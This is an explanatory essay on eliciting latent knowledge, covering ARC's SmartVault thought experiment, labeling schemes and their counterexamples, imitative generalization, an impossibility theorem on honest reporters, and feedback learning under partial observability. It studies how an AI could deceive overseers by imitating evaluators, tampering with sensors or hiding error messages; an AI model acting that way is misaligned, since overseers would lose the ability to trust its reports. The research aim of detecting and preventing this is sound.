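- **The model understands the question.** It is enough that the model can predict what people would say in almost any hypothetical case that someone might raise to clarify the words. A model that can do this for "diamond" and "still in the room" knows what the owners are asking.
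- **The answer is plainly wrong.** The question should be about something concrete that people can easily grasp, and the situation should be a typical example of it. A robber who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off has clearly stolen it. If someone replaced its atoms one at a time over many years with other carbon atoms, people could argue about whether that was theft.
- **The model knows better.** The strongest sign is that it correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while saying that the event didn't happen.

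ARC adds a more exact test for the last of these. Suppose a robber has put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the predictor forecasts that the screen will tear next week and reveal an empty pedestal. That forecast will do well only if the diamond is gone. If it also depends on some part of the predictor's computation that reliably tracks whether the diamond is there, it is hard to deny that the predictor knows the diamond is gone. A reporter that says the diamond is safe has then clearly failed.

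These conditions exclude much that people might want to know. ARC imagines that Bob's brain contains tiny machines that nobody has any concept of. When Alice asks Bob for a random number, the machines make him say seven. ARC would accept "it was random" as the explanation, because people expect nothing more. But suppose she asks for the capital of France, and the machines have replaced the part of his brain that remembers it, so they work out the answer and make him say "Paris". Then it would be plainly wrong to say that he answered because he had learned it at school.

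### Are Bayes nets too simple?

Large neural networks do not reason by inference in a single Bayes net. They probably use a mixture of rules of thumb, correlations, different models for different situations, and methods nobody has thought of. One might therefore doubt that we can learn anything about real systems from the SmartVault.

ARC agrees that real predictors are messier than this, but replies that a predictor could work by doing inference in a Bayes net, and a method meant to succeed however the predictor reasons must succeed here too. It would also be odd for a method to handle a messy predictor but fail with a tidy one, where the honest answer is easy to describe. ARC expects real predictors to do something like this kind of inference at least some of the time, and it found similar failures in several other simple test cases. Mess might delay the problem, however. As a caricature,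 ARC imagines a method that works for Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters. It might keep working for a messy system of up to a trillion, because most of the parameters in such a system don't belong to a single large model.

ARC's reply is convincing if the aim is a method that never fails. It is much weaker evidence of how often training would produce an imitating reporter in practice, which an invented example can't establish. Still, the two reporters can fit the labels equally well without any assumption about Bayes nets. People's answers depend on what they can observe. If a network can compute that dependence, and people are right about every training clip, then a reporter that predicts their answers will fit every label, as an honest one does, however the predictor works inside.

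### Is there a "real answer" to report?

A commenter on one of Christiano's 2021 posts raised a more philosophical objection. They couldn't see what separated the two reporters, since Christiano had said that one of them gives the real answer but not how to tell real answers from fake ones. The commenter doubted that real answers exist at all, because people set up the training and decide which answers are useful, which makes any "real" answer ultimately a human one.

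Christiano conceded that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly. But everyone accepts that people can be mistaken or manipulated, so what a person would say can differ from what is true. In his example, a model reports that nobody entered a data centre, when in fact someone got in, took control of the drives that held the surveillance logs, and altered the logs to remove every trace. If an answer like that is a crucial step towards a catastrophe, it is worth asking why it was wrong, whatever one thinks about truth in general.

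The commenter answered that "nobody entered" can be ambiguous, since someone investigating a break-in might reasonably say it when the only visitor was an authorized employee. But the commenter accepted that the answer is still wrong in Christiano's example, where an intruder did get in. Some questions do have no single right answer, so ARC's conditions for a clear failure leave out ambiguous cases.

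Some answers to a question can be better than others even when the question relies on a mistaken concept. ARC imagines people who think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests caught flu at a party, ARC would like the AI to say that miasma was present, since that is the people's word for whatever makes guests fall ill together. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, ARC would like it to say that miasma was not the cause, even though the illness looked the same. ARC wouldn't use this example to argue against a training method, because these people's idea of miasma is too vague. Questions about whether a camera shows the room are much clearer.

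ARC also gives an example, set in the Game of Life, in which the honest answer is exact. The game is a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change by fixed rules. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The people of this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. From changes in these counts, they have learned to recognize an object that adds five to the count and moves diagonally, but they don't know that it is a particular pattern of five live cells.

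The predictor tracks the cells. If someone asks whether this object is at a certain place at a certain time, the honest reporter adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which the five-cell pattern is there. The imitating reporter reduces each history to its counts, works out what people would infer from them, and reports that probability. If some other arrangement of cells produced the same counts, both the people and the imitating reporter would be wrong about whether the pattern was there.

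We can't yet write down the honest answer in this way for real networks. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define exactly what it means for an agent to be honest, using diagrams that relate its training environment to its own picture of the world. Nobody knows how to draw such a diagram for a large neural network. An honest reporter is therefore hard to recognize, but it still differs from one that imitates the labeler.

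## Can better labels tell the two reporters apart?

Both reporters fit every label in the SmartVault because the owners labelled only thefts that anyone watching the video could see. To separate them, the owners need clips where the video looks normal but the labeller knows the diamond is gone. ARC considered several ways to get such labels. Even assuming the practical difficulties of each could be overcome, it found a dishonest reporter that fits the new labels every time.

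### Labels from the person who planned the theft

A trusted person could operate the vault by hand and try to fool a colleague who watches the video. The operator writes the label because they know what the plan was meant to do.

In ARC's example, a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. The observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the video is genuine. An observer who thinks of three weaknesses at random will include the right one 3% of the time. A reporter that predicts the observer's answer will therefore get about 97% of these clips wrong, while an honest reporter will get them right whenever the predictor has detected the trick.

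But a reporter could also check for all 100 weaknesses, using only concepts that people have but applying them more thoroughly than any person does. This reporter fits the operator's labels about as well as an honest one. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the video will look normal, it has presumably identified the weakness the operator used, and a thorough reporter can identify it too. If the predictor missed the weakness, the honest reporter also gives the wrong answer.

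The thorough reporter fails once the AI running the vault makes plans that no person could have made. ARC imagines an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that people don't know, and corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. Nobody can find this attack by going through a list of known weaknesses. Predicting what an operator would say doesn't help either, because a human operator who carried out the attack would probably have found it by accident, and would be as surprised as the observer.

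### Labels from people with AI assistants

People could learn about the transistors if AI assistants did research and explained the results. An operator could then use the new physics to plan a theft, and label the clip correctly. A reporter limited to what people knew beforehand would get that clip wrong.

Researchers have proposed several ways to train such assistants safely. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to AI assistants, and combines their answers. A new model learns to produce the combined answer directly and can then serve as a better assistant. In debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge. Both methods are meant to break a task that people can't evaluate into small steps they can evaluate. These methods may not work, but ARC assumes that they do and that the assistants honestly explain whatever they discover.

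Even then, explaining a fact may take more computation than learning it. The predictor learned what it knows through gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, while the assistants have to find ideas that people can follow. There is no particular reason to expect both processes to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. ARC compares a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model could take much more computation to train.

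This matters because ARC wants a solution that takes only slightly more resources than training the predictor alone. People might then learn about the transistors but not about some other effect that the predictor uses. A reporter could fit all the labels by reasoning as well as possible with every concept people can learn within that limit, and still miss any theft that depended on the other effect.

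The argument depends on the budget, because if overseers spent ten times as much, their assistants might be able to explain everything that matters. ARC also allows that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. It presents the gap between learning and explaining as plausible and doesn't try to measure it.

### Imitative generalization

If gradient descent is good at finding knowledge, people could use it to improve their own understanding of the world. In *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) proposed a way to do this, now called imitative generalization. He thought it might solve the problem described in his essay on inaccessible information, which he had published a month earlier.

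The method searches for a set of notes, Z, that helps people make good predictions. Imagine a factory with records of old machines. Each record gives x, a description of a machine and its sound, and y, whether it broke within a month. People judge how plausible the notes look before they see any records, which is Prior(Z). They also judge how likely each outcome would be if the notes were true, and a model f learns to predict those judgments. The search looks for the notes that maximize

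log Prior(Z) + sum over all records of log f(y | x, Z)

People then use the best notes to answer new questions, and another model learns to predict their answers. Nobody has to study all the records, because each judgment involves the notes and at most one record.

Here are some invented scores, using natural logarithms. By coincidence, the blue machines in the factory's records are also the ones that rattled.

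| Notes | Prior | Probability given to each actual outcome | Score with 100 records | Score with 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Machines that rattle will break" | 1 in 10 | 0.9 | −12.8 | −107.7 |
| "Blue machines will break" | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | −19.7 | −114.6 |
| A page of formulas that nobody can connect to machine parts | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99 | −14.8 | −23.9 |

The notes about rattling and the notes about blue paint fit the records equally well, so a network trained directly on the records might learn either rule. Imitative generalization selects the notes about rattling because people find them more plausible. Its appeal is that human judgment, rather than a network's inductive bias, determines how to generalize from the records to new cases.

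A reader asked whether this only moves the problem, since a network still has to predict what people would say. Christiano replied that people can label as many new questions as they like, chosen at random from the ones the network will face, so it never has to answer a kind of question it wasn't trained on. Another commenter pointed out that a network trained on N answers and then used on 10N questions could give a disastrous answer at random once in every 10N questions. It would have about a 90% chance of giving no such answer in training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that random samples only guarantee good answers on average. He regarded rare failures as a separate problem that overseers can work on only once they can tell good answers from bad ones.

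A few pages of notes can't hold everything a large network learns from billions of records, so Christiano suggested letting Z grow to the size of a library, with a second network producing whichever passage someone needs. Two models could debate what the library implies, and a person could judge the debate after reading only the passages they cite. Christiano was less hopeful in a later comment, where he wrote that the notes would probably have to look a lot like a network's weights to compete with an ordinary network, and that the method might in some sense just restate the original problem.

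### When the best model has no word for diamond

The last row of the table shows how this can go wrong. With 100 records, the page of formulas loses because people find it so implausible. With 1,000 records, it wins easily, because each record adds to its advantage in prediction while the penalty for implausibility stays the same. People who adopt the formulas can forecast breakdowns very well, but the formulas don't help them tell whether a particular part is cracked, since they don't mention parts or cracks.

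ARC calls this an ontology mismatch. An ontology here is the set of things a model uses to describe the world. ARC had hoped imitative generalization would improve people's understanding of transistors without changing their idea of a diamond. In the worst case, the best model has no variable for diamonds, and people who adopt it can predict the video but can't say where the diamond is. The model might instead have a variable called "diamond" that stands for something else, which could be worse if nobody noticed. People could keep using their old concepts alongside the new model, but then the model wouldn't improve their labels.

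The standard example of mismatched concepts is a person who thinks in solid objects and an AI that thinks in atoms. ARC doesn't think such a tidy mismatch is very likely. It worries more about models whose concepts are neither more detailed nor more general than ours, and may not be recognizable as concepts. In 2021, researchers who looked inside large language models could recognize some of the computations, but there were many they couldn't. ARC thought these models might mostly use human concepts that researchers hadn't found yet. It was unsure whether the mismatch made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge.

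People who receive a strange model are still better off than people who have to invent it. ARC compares them to people who live in a simulation and receive its source code from the aliens running it. Discovering the simulation's rules by experiment might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code and a program that turns it into video, people might find how it corresponds to everyday objects within a few years, and the right answer might be obvious once they saw it. But ARC wants to know how people would recognize the right correspondence for any model they might receive. Until someone can describe that, people can only label the cases they are sure of and hope that training finds the honest reporter.

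### An imitator for every labeler

Each improvement rules out one dishonest reporter and leaves a more capable one:

| Who writes the labels | Reporter that no longer fits | Dishonest reporter that still fits | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone watching the video | None | Predicts what a viewer would conclude | The theft doesn't show on the video |
| The person who planned the theft | The one that predicts a viewer | Reasons as well as possible with existing human concepts | The theft uses something unknown to people |
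| A planner taught by AI assistants | The one limited to existing concepts | Reasons with every concept people can afford to learn | The theft uses something too costly to explain |
| People who adopt the best predictive model | The one limited to concepts that assistants can explain | Reasons with whatever people can still connect to diamonds | The best model represents the diamond in a way that people can't recognize |

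Let H be any process that produces labels. A reporter that answers every question x with H(x) fits all of H's labels. A better process H′ rules out this reporter if H′(x) differs from H(x) on at least one labelled question. But a reporter that answers with H′(x) fits all the new labels, and it is wrong wherever H′ would be wrong.

Some entrants to the Alignment Research Center's 2022 prize contest proposed training on the judgments of a sequence of increasingly careful evaluators, H(1), H(2) and so on up to H(N), hoping that the reporter would extend the trend all the way to the truth. The Center objected that the reporter might instead learn H(M) for some M larger than N. Such an evaluator would be more careful than any in the training data, but a good enough trick could still fool it.

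The overseers could attach the evaluator's number n to each label and train the reporter to reproduce each evaluator's particular mistakes. A single imitator of H(M) would then fit the labels badly. The overseers could later ask for the answer of evaluator number one million. But if the reporter has learned how the labels were produced, it has also learned that no such evaluator exists. It might then infer that a label marked "one million" is probably a clerical error, and answer on that basis.

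### When imitation costs too much

The reporter that answers H(x) always exists as a mathematical function, but a network may not be able to compute it. If a vault's owners had a team of investigators spend a month on each clip, no reporter could carry out that investigation in the second it has to answer.

Encryption is the clearest case. An operator can write a message, encrypt it, and label the clip with the original message. Someone who sees only the encrypted text might need longer than the age of the universe to recover the message, so a reporter that reasons from the text can't match the label. But the predictor usually can't decrypt the message either, so the honest reporter also fails. ARC saw more hope in problems that are hard but not impossible, where the predictor has already done the computation and an honest reporter can reuse it. It could not rule out that a clever set of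 training clips would give the honest reporter a large enough advantage in this way.

But a reporter can predict the investigation's result without repeating it. If the investigators were right about every clip in training, the reporter can predict their answers very well from the predictor's own belief about the diamond. One possible reporter answers "gone" when the predictor believes both that the diamond is gone and that the thief left evidence the team would find. This reporter fits every training label, but it gives the wrong answer when a thief takes the diamond without leaving such evidence.

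But this reporter has to translate the predictor's belief about the diamond correctly before it applies the extra condition about evidence. So when a labeling process takes too much computation to simulate, the remaining imitator may contain the honest reporter. ARC thought that getting this far would solve the hardest part of the problem, even if the imitator sometimes answered differently from the honest reporter.

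A predictor that forecasts the investigators' report may already represent what they will conclude, and a reporter could read off that conclusion without looking at the diamond. The investigators' labels therefore help most when the predictor doesn't model the investigators. The Alignment Research Center accepts that the ultimate labeler, in which AI helps people train better AI that helps them again, may be too slow or complex to imitate. It may also be right about every question, in which case imitating it would do no harm. Nobody has shown that either is true.

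### Hidden sensors and later evidence

Labels can also come from observing the world, without anyone having to understand the plan. The owners might hide extra cameras and microphones that the predictor isn't trained to forecast, and check them before writing each label. A theft that fools the main camera may show up on a hidden one. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes an imitator that these labels don't rule out, which forecasts the readings of all the sensors and reports what a person would infer from them. It may be able to guess where the hidden sensors are, perhaps from the owners' past behaviour. When it is unsure whether a sensor is present, it can assume there is one and work out what it would show.

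The owners could also ask a model to predict what sensors they never installed would have shown. They would train it on many real sensors, each with a written description, then give it descriptions of imaginary ones. Because every sensor described in training existed, a model that knows the new one was never built may conclude that something odd has happened to the data, and its forecast may have little to do with the room. Some tampering would also defeat every possible sensor. In an extreme example, tiny machines replace everything in the room with copies. If someone breaks an egg, the machines imitate the sound of cracking and quickly make a yolk.

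Waiting for more evidence is often cheaper than building sensors. If the thief's screen in front of the camera tears a week later, the owners can correct their label. Such corrections rule out a reporter that considers only what people can see at the time, but not one that answers "gone" only when somebody will eventually find out. That reporter is wrong about thefts that nobody ever discovers.

The owners might speed things up with an experiment, such as an X-ray of the pedestal. But an experiment proposed by an AI could itself tamper with the room and create false evidence of a theft. The owners might then measure how many steps it takes to make a room look suspicious, on the theory that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than faking it. The Alignment Research Center gives a counterexample in which tampering that takes 10N + 100 steps can be exposed in N steps. Faking a theft in an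 untouched room takes a little over 100 steps, while exposing the tampering in a room that someone spent 2,100 steps disguising takes 200. The disguised room would therefore look safer than the untouched one.

These are all worst cases, and the Alignment Research Center claims only that they are possible. Hidden sensors and follow-up checks would catch many real thefts, and they would give a reporter harder training examples than the video alone. But they can't provide labels for tampering that no sensor or later check reveals.

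### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has a much stronger kind of label. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a function that encodes the prime numbers can equal zero. Alpöge released the proof only as source code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

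A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The certificate rests on four findings: the formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. Only the first requires a person to understand any mathematics, so nobody had to follow the 17 million lines that come after the statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written for Lean, and experts had carefully vetted the library's version.

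AI also helped with the checking. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to run a series of checks, and one independent checker accepted the full proof in under half an hour. Anyone can run the same checks, and dozens of people reported that the code compiled correctly for them, so readers don't have to trust one AI to vouch for another. If the assistant had misreported a result, people would soon have found out.

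Explaining the proof went more slowly. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with three AI systems. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright, although Rubinstein's machine checks of the complete proof had finished the day before. This is a small real example of people knowing that something is true before they, or their AI assistants, can explain why. It is weak evidence that explanation takes more work in general, because the proof was only two days old.

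An imitating reporter is harmless when the question is whether some code proves a given statement. It predicts the verdict of several separately written proof checkers, and that verdict is correct unless the checkers share a fault. But people can run the checkers themselves, so they don't need a reporter for this question. A reporter would be more useful for statements that have no proof yet. Checked proofs and disproofs could provide its training labels, but two different reporters could again fit those labels. One reports whether the predictor believes a statement, and the other predicts whether someone is likely to find a proof. They differ on a statement that the predictor believes because of strong numerical evidence but that nobody is close to proving.

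Most questions about the world have no such checker. To prove that the diamond is in the room, someone would have to write down axioms that describe the room, and no proof can show that the axioms match it. Engineers can prove that the camera's software meets its specification, which would remove many of the 100 weaknesses. But that proof relies on the hardware working as described, so it wouldn't cover the attack on the transistors. In Christiano's table of things people would like to know, the senate's secret alliances and the hidden damage in a machine have no checker either. The exception is whether an argument is correct, which a checker can verify if someone can write the argument in a language like Lean.

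## Can training that looks only at answers ever guarantee honesty?

Each of ARC's counterexamples deals with one way of producing labels. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that a training method that looks only at answers may return a model that has learned to predict the scoring, even when every answer in training is scored correctly. The proof is short, and its importance depends mostly on its assumptions.

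### Drawing the training set-up

A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net that also has decision variables, which an agent chooses, and utility variables, which measure how well the agent has done. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees that variable before choosing.

Suppose an AI weather reporter says each day whether it is raining in a distant valley. It sees the reading of a rain gauge there. Its developers see only a webcam picture, from which they form their own view, and they reward the AI when its answer agrees with them. The arrows then run along two paths:

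rain → gauge → AI's answer → reward

rain → webcam → developers' view → reward

A variable is observable if the developers can see its value, and latent if they can't. Here the picture is observable and the rain is latent. Rewards can depend only on observable variables, so the developers can't directly reward the AI for saying "rain" when it rains.

A training strategy consists of a reward, a way of collecting data, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a trained agent. Developers can collect data only under some conditions. In the valley, the webcam may have worked on every day of training but could later freeze on a picture of a sunny afternoon. An agent is robustly capable in training if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every condition in training. Friedl and colleagues treat the whole system as one agent that is both the predictor and the reporter.

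### Honest answers that are false

An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. An honest agent can be wrong because it lacks information, like the predictor whose data didn't show the hairline crack, or because it doesn't trust the information it has. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee whose linesmen are never wrong about offside. He is convinced they took bribes, so he ignores their correct report and disallows a good goal. He is still honest because he reports what he believes.

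Under this definition, honesty doesn't depend on how sure the agent is. An honest agent that sees a 40% chance that the diamond is gone will say it is still there, because that is its best guess. The vault's owners might well reject a plan with a 40% chance of theft, so they would also want to know the probability. Friedl and colleagues based their definition on best guesses partly because language models usually make plain assertions, and they accept that other interpretations of a question would need a different definition.

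If an agent has all the information it needs and understands the world well enough, its honest answers are also truthful. The proof builds on Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes to its environment must have a nearly correct model of that environment. If the agent falls short of the best possible reward by at most δ, its probabilities are wrong by at most Cδ, for some constant C. When the agent's observations settle the question, the right answer has a true probability of 1, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 − Cδ. If Cδ is below one half, the right answer is the agent's best guess.

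The result holds in almost all environments where the agent's answer affects only its reward and where no single policy is best under all conditions. It also assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so it doesn't address the ontology mismatch that worried ARC. Observations also often don't settle a question. For example, if 97% was the right probability of a theft given the SmartVault predictor's observations, those observations left some doubt.

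### When the right reward favours honesty

Rewarding true answers favours honest ones in many more cases, even when the agent is wrong about the world. An agent that aims for reward does best by giving the answer it thinks is most likely to be true. Suppose the weather reporter thinks that rain is 80% likely, and the developers always find out the truth before they score its answer. Its expected reward is then 0.8 for saying "rain" and 0.2 for saying "dry". Random scoring mistakes don't change which answer is better. If the developers score one answer in ten wrongly, the expected reward is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for "rain" and 0.26 for "dry".

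Predictable mistakes are different because they can reward dishonesty. Suppose the webcam's lens mists over on cold mornings, and the developers take the mist for rain. An agent that has noticed this gets more reward by saying "rain" on cold, dry mornings. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because it has to repeat the mistakes to get the highest reward. Real training often stops short of the highest reward, so we can't tell from the theorem how many of the mistakes an actual model would copy.

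Economists know several ways to reward honesty. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues point out that this works only because the auctioneer hands over the object. But overseers want honest answers to questions that nobody will ever score, so training has to shape what the agent does when it gets no reward.

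### The impossibility theorem

Now suppose that the scoring in training is perfect. The theorem has four premises:

1. The agent earns its reward by matching the best guess of an evaluator, which may be a person or any other process that scores answers.
2. The evaluator's guess is right under every training condition.
3. It is wrong under at least one other condition.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training.

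Instead of an honest agent, the strategy may therefore return an *evaluation simulator*, an agent that gives the evaluator's best guess. In the terms used so far, this is an imitating reporter.

The proof compares two rewards:

R₁ = 1 if the agent gives the most probable answer in light of what it observes, and 0 otherwise

R₂ = 1 if the agent gives the evaluator's answer, and 0 otherwise

By the second premise, these rewards favour the same answers under every training condition. An agent that earns as much R₂ as possible under all conditions, including those outside training, therefore also earns as much R₁ as possible under the training conditions. It is robustly capable there, so by the fourth premise the strategy may return it. By the third premise, the evaluator is wrong under some condition, such as a wet day when the webcam has frozen on a sunny picture. On that day the agent says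 "dry" and earns no R₁, while an honest agent that has read the gauge says "rain".

The argument relies most on its fourth premise, that training might return any agent with a perfect score. The first three establish that an imitator can get a perfect score in training, which ARC had already argued with the SmartVault. Together, the four premises immediately imply that training might return the imitator. Friedl and colleagues make this argument more precise. They define honesty and capability, and their result holds for any evaluator that is right throughout training and wrong somewhere else.

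### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that training only on answers can't guarantee honesty, but not how likely that training is to produce an imitator. It would be true whether one training run in a billion produced an imitator or nearly all of them did.

The theorem is also partly about what the developers know. By definition, a strategy is indifferent between two agents if it could return either one *for all the developers know*. If a method always returned an honest agent but nobody knew why, it would still count as indifferent, and the theorem would apply to it. So the theorem rules out a guarantee, but the criterion requires only that a method work, which it can do without one. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any knowledge is inaccessible.

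In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues make the stronger claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. The proof doesn't quite establish this, because a strategy can score only answers and still not be indifferent. For instance, it might return the shortest program that gets a perfect score. If someone proved that this program was honest, the developers would have their guarantee. This strategy arguably depends on how programs are written as well as how they behave, but it needs only labels that people can produce, which is all the criterion requires. The example doesn't show that any real inductive bias favours honesty in this way.

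Another possible solution is to inspect the agent's internal computation. If the developers could find its belief about rain inside the network, they could reward the agent for reporting that belief even on days when the webcam had frozen. But they would need some way to recognize the belief. A detector trained on days when they knew the weather might learn to detect what the webcam shows, which would leave them with the same problem. The theorem also applies to a reporter that reads the predictor's internal computation, as long as training judges the reporter only by its answers.

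The developers could also train under a wider range of conditions, including days when the webcam is frozen. If they still rely on the picture, they will reward "dry" on wet days, and an honest agent will no longer get the highest score. If they send someone to the valley instead, they can score those days correctly and rule out an agent that predicts what the webcam shows. But as with ARC's better labels, an agent that predicts the visitor's answers would still get a perfect score.

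AI systems that act over many steps may face too many conditions for training to cover. *Norms at a Price* (2026), a paper on training AI systems to follow rules, argues that the number of possible courses of action grows combinatorially with the length of a task. Ten options at each of 20 steps already give 10²⁰ possible courses. The paper also points out that people value autonomous systems because nobody has to watch each action. Developers can't include unscored situations in this training, because it requires scoring every situation it uses. The system's behavior in the remaining situations gets no training signal and depends on inductive bias alone.

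### Green, grue and random seeds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes an older, philosophical version of this problem, Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses predict different colors for an emerald first examined after that date.

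Mentioning a date in its definition doesn't disqualify "grue", because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman's answer was that people should prefer words they have often used in past predictions. That would rule out the reporter that answers "banana" after 2022. It helps much less with an imitating reporter, because "the diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there" are both ordinary ideas. Goodman's rule also describes how people choose between hypotheses, and a network may choose differently.

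The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s are a more sweeping result about learning from data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain them with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings, which gives eight possible histories. Any rule that predicts each morning from the earlier ones makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule does only as well as guessing on average.

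Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that a method that learns from data alone must have an inductive bias, but they reject the conclusion some people have drawn that no learning method is better than any other. They reply that treating every history as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't need to treat every history as equally likely, because it concerns two particular ways of answering and doesn't average over all possible worlds.

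There is also evidence that ordinary training leaves important behaviour undetermined. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They trained models for images, medical scans, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. The models did about equally well on ordinary tests but differed on stress tests, which check how a model behaves in specially chosen or altered cases.

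D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data reward the wrong behaviour. For example, one model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped it predict the diagnosis, so training favoured using them. The theorem about learnable mistakes describes a similar problem, because imitating the evaluator scores higher than honesty. The impossibility theorem describes underspecification, where the two score equally, so a better inductive bias might fix the problem without making the model worse at its task. But the experiments didn't involve honest reporters, so they don't show how often a change of seed would turn one into an imitator.

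### Feedback from people who see only part of the situation

Friedl and colleagues assume that developers treat the evaluator's judgments as correct. But if developers knew how the evaluator goes wrong, they might learn something even from mistaken feedback.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this possibility for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare examples of a model's behaviour, and training makes the behaviour they prefer more likely. Lang and colleagues assume that people see only part of what happened and form beliefs about the rest. They rate what they see by averaging over what might have happened:

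apparent value = sum over possible events of (person's probability for the event × its true value)

A person is more likely to prefer an example that appears more valuable. In one scenario, an AI assistant installs software and can hide any error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. Someone who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant didn't try will rate the result at −0.6. That is higher than the −5 for a visible failure, so ordinary training teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

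An assistant can improve its apparent performance by making people overestimate it more, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. They also describe *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up some real value to keep people from underestimating it. For example, it might print a long log that nobody wants to read to prove that an installation worked. They prove that when what happened fully determines what people see, a policy that looks best but isn't must do at least one of these things, compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look best.

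Ordinary training goes wrong here because it treats people as if they had seen everything. Lang and colleagues then suppose that the developers know exactly what people believe when they see each possible log. Given those beliefs, the developers can look for true values that would explain the feedback. With unlimited comparisons, they can work out the value of each course of events, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best, if no other set of values would produce the same feedback.

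This condition sometimes fails. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Suppose people think the two cases are equally likely and rate what they see at 4. The true values could be 4 for both, or −92 if the assistant was not set to hide errors and 100 if it was, since both pairs average 4. Even a learner given people's beliefs might infer that they strongly prefer errors to be hidden. In the scenario with the long log, by contrast, the feedback does determine the values. Lang and colleagues assume that an episode's value is the sum of the values of its moments, which rules out all the alternatives.

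They tested the method on four versions of these scenarios, using a simulated person whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary training failed in all four, while taking the person's beliefs into account produced the best policy in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case didn't determine the values. They also proved that when the feedback does determine the values, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the values.

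Knowing people's beliefs doesn't solve the SmartVault problem, however. Lang and colleagues want to learn what people value, and their method requires knowing which course of events each example involved. The vault's owners already know that they don't want the diamond stolen, but they need to find out whether it was. If they say "safe" both when the diamond is there and when a thief has fooled the camera, they can't use even a perfect model of their beliefs to determine which of the two happened, although it can explain their answer.

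*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes people's beliefs in terms of features they care about, because people don't form beliefs about every detail of a situation. In one example, someone rates pieces of code for validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security holes. If the reviewer never notices a security hole, the ratings contain no information about how bad security holes are, and a learner could even conclude that they are good.

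One more sample can fix this. Suppose the reviewer gives 2 points to valid code with a security hole they missed, and −8 to similar code where they spotted one. A learner that knows what the reviewer noticed can infer from the first rating that validity is worth 2, and then from the second that a security hole is worth −10, so the first piece of code should also have scored −8. In general, the learner can determine the values if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of the combinations the reviewer believed they saw.

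In practice, developers know people's beliefs only roughly, and those beliefs can change. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in a human study that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies the reverse problem, in which the learner sees only part of the situation. Modelling the hidden part can help there too, by letting the learner distinguish cases that look alike, but the benefit depends on how accurate the estimated beliefs are.

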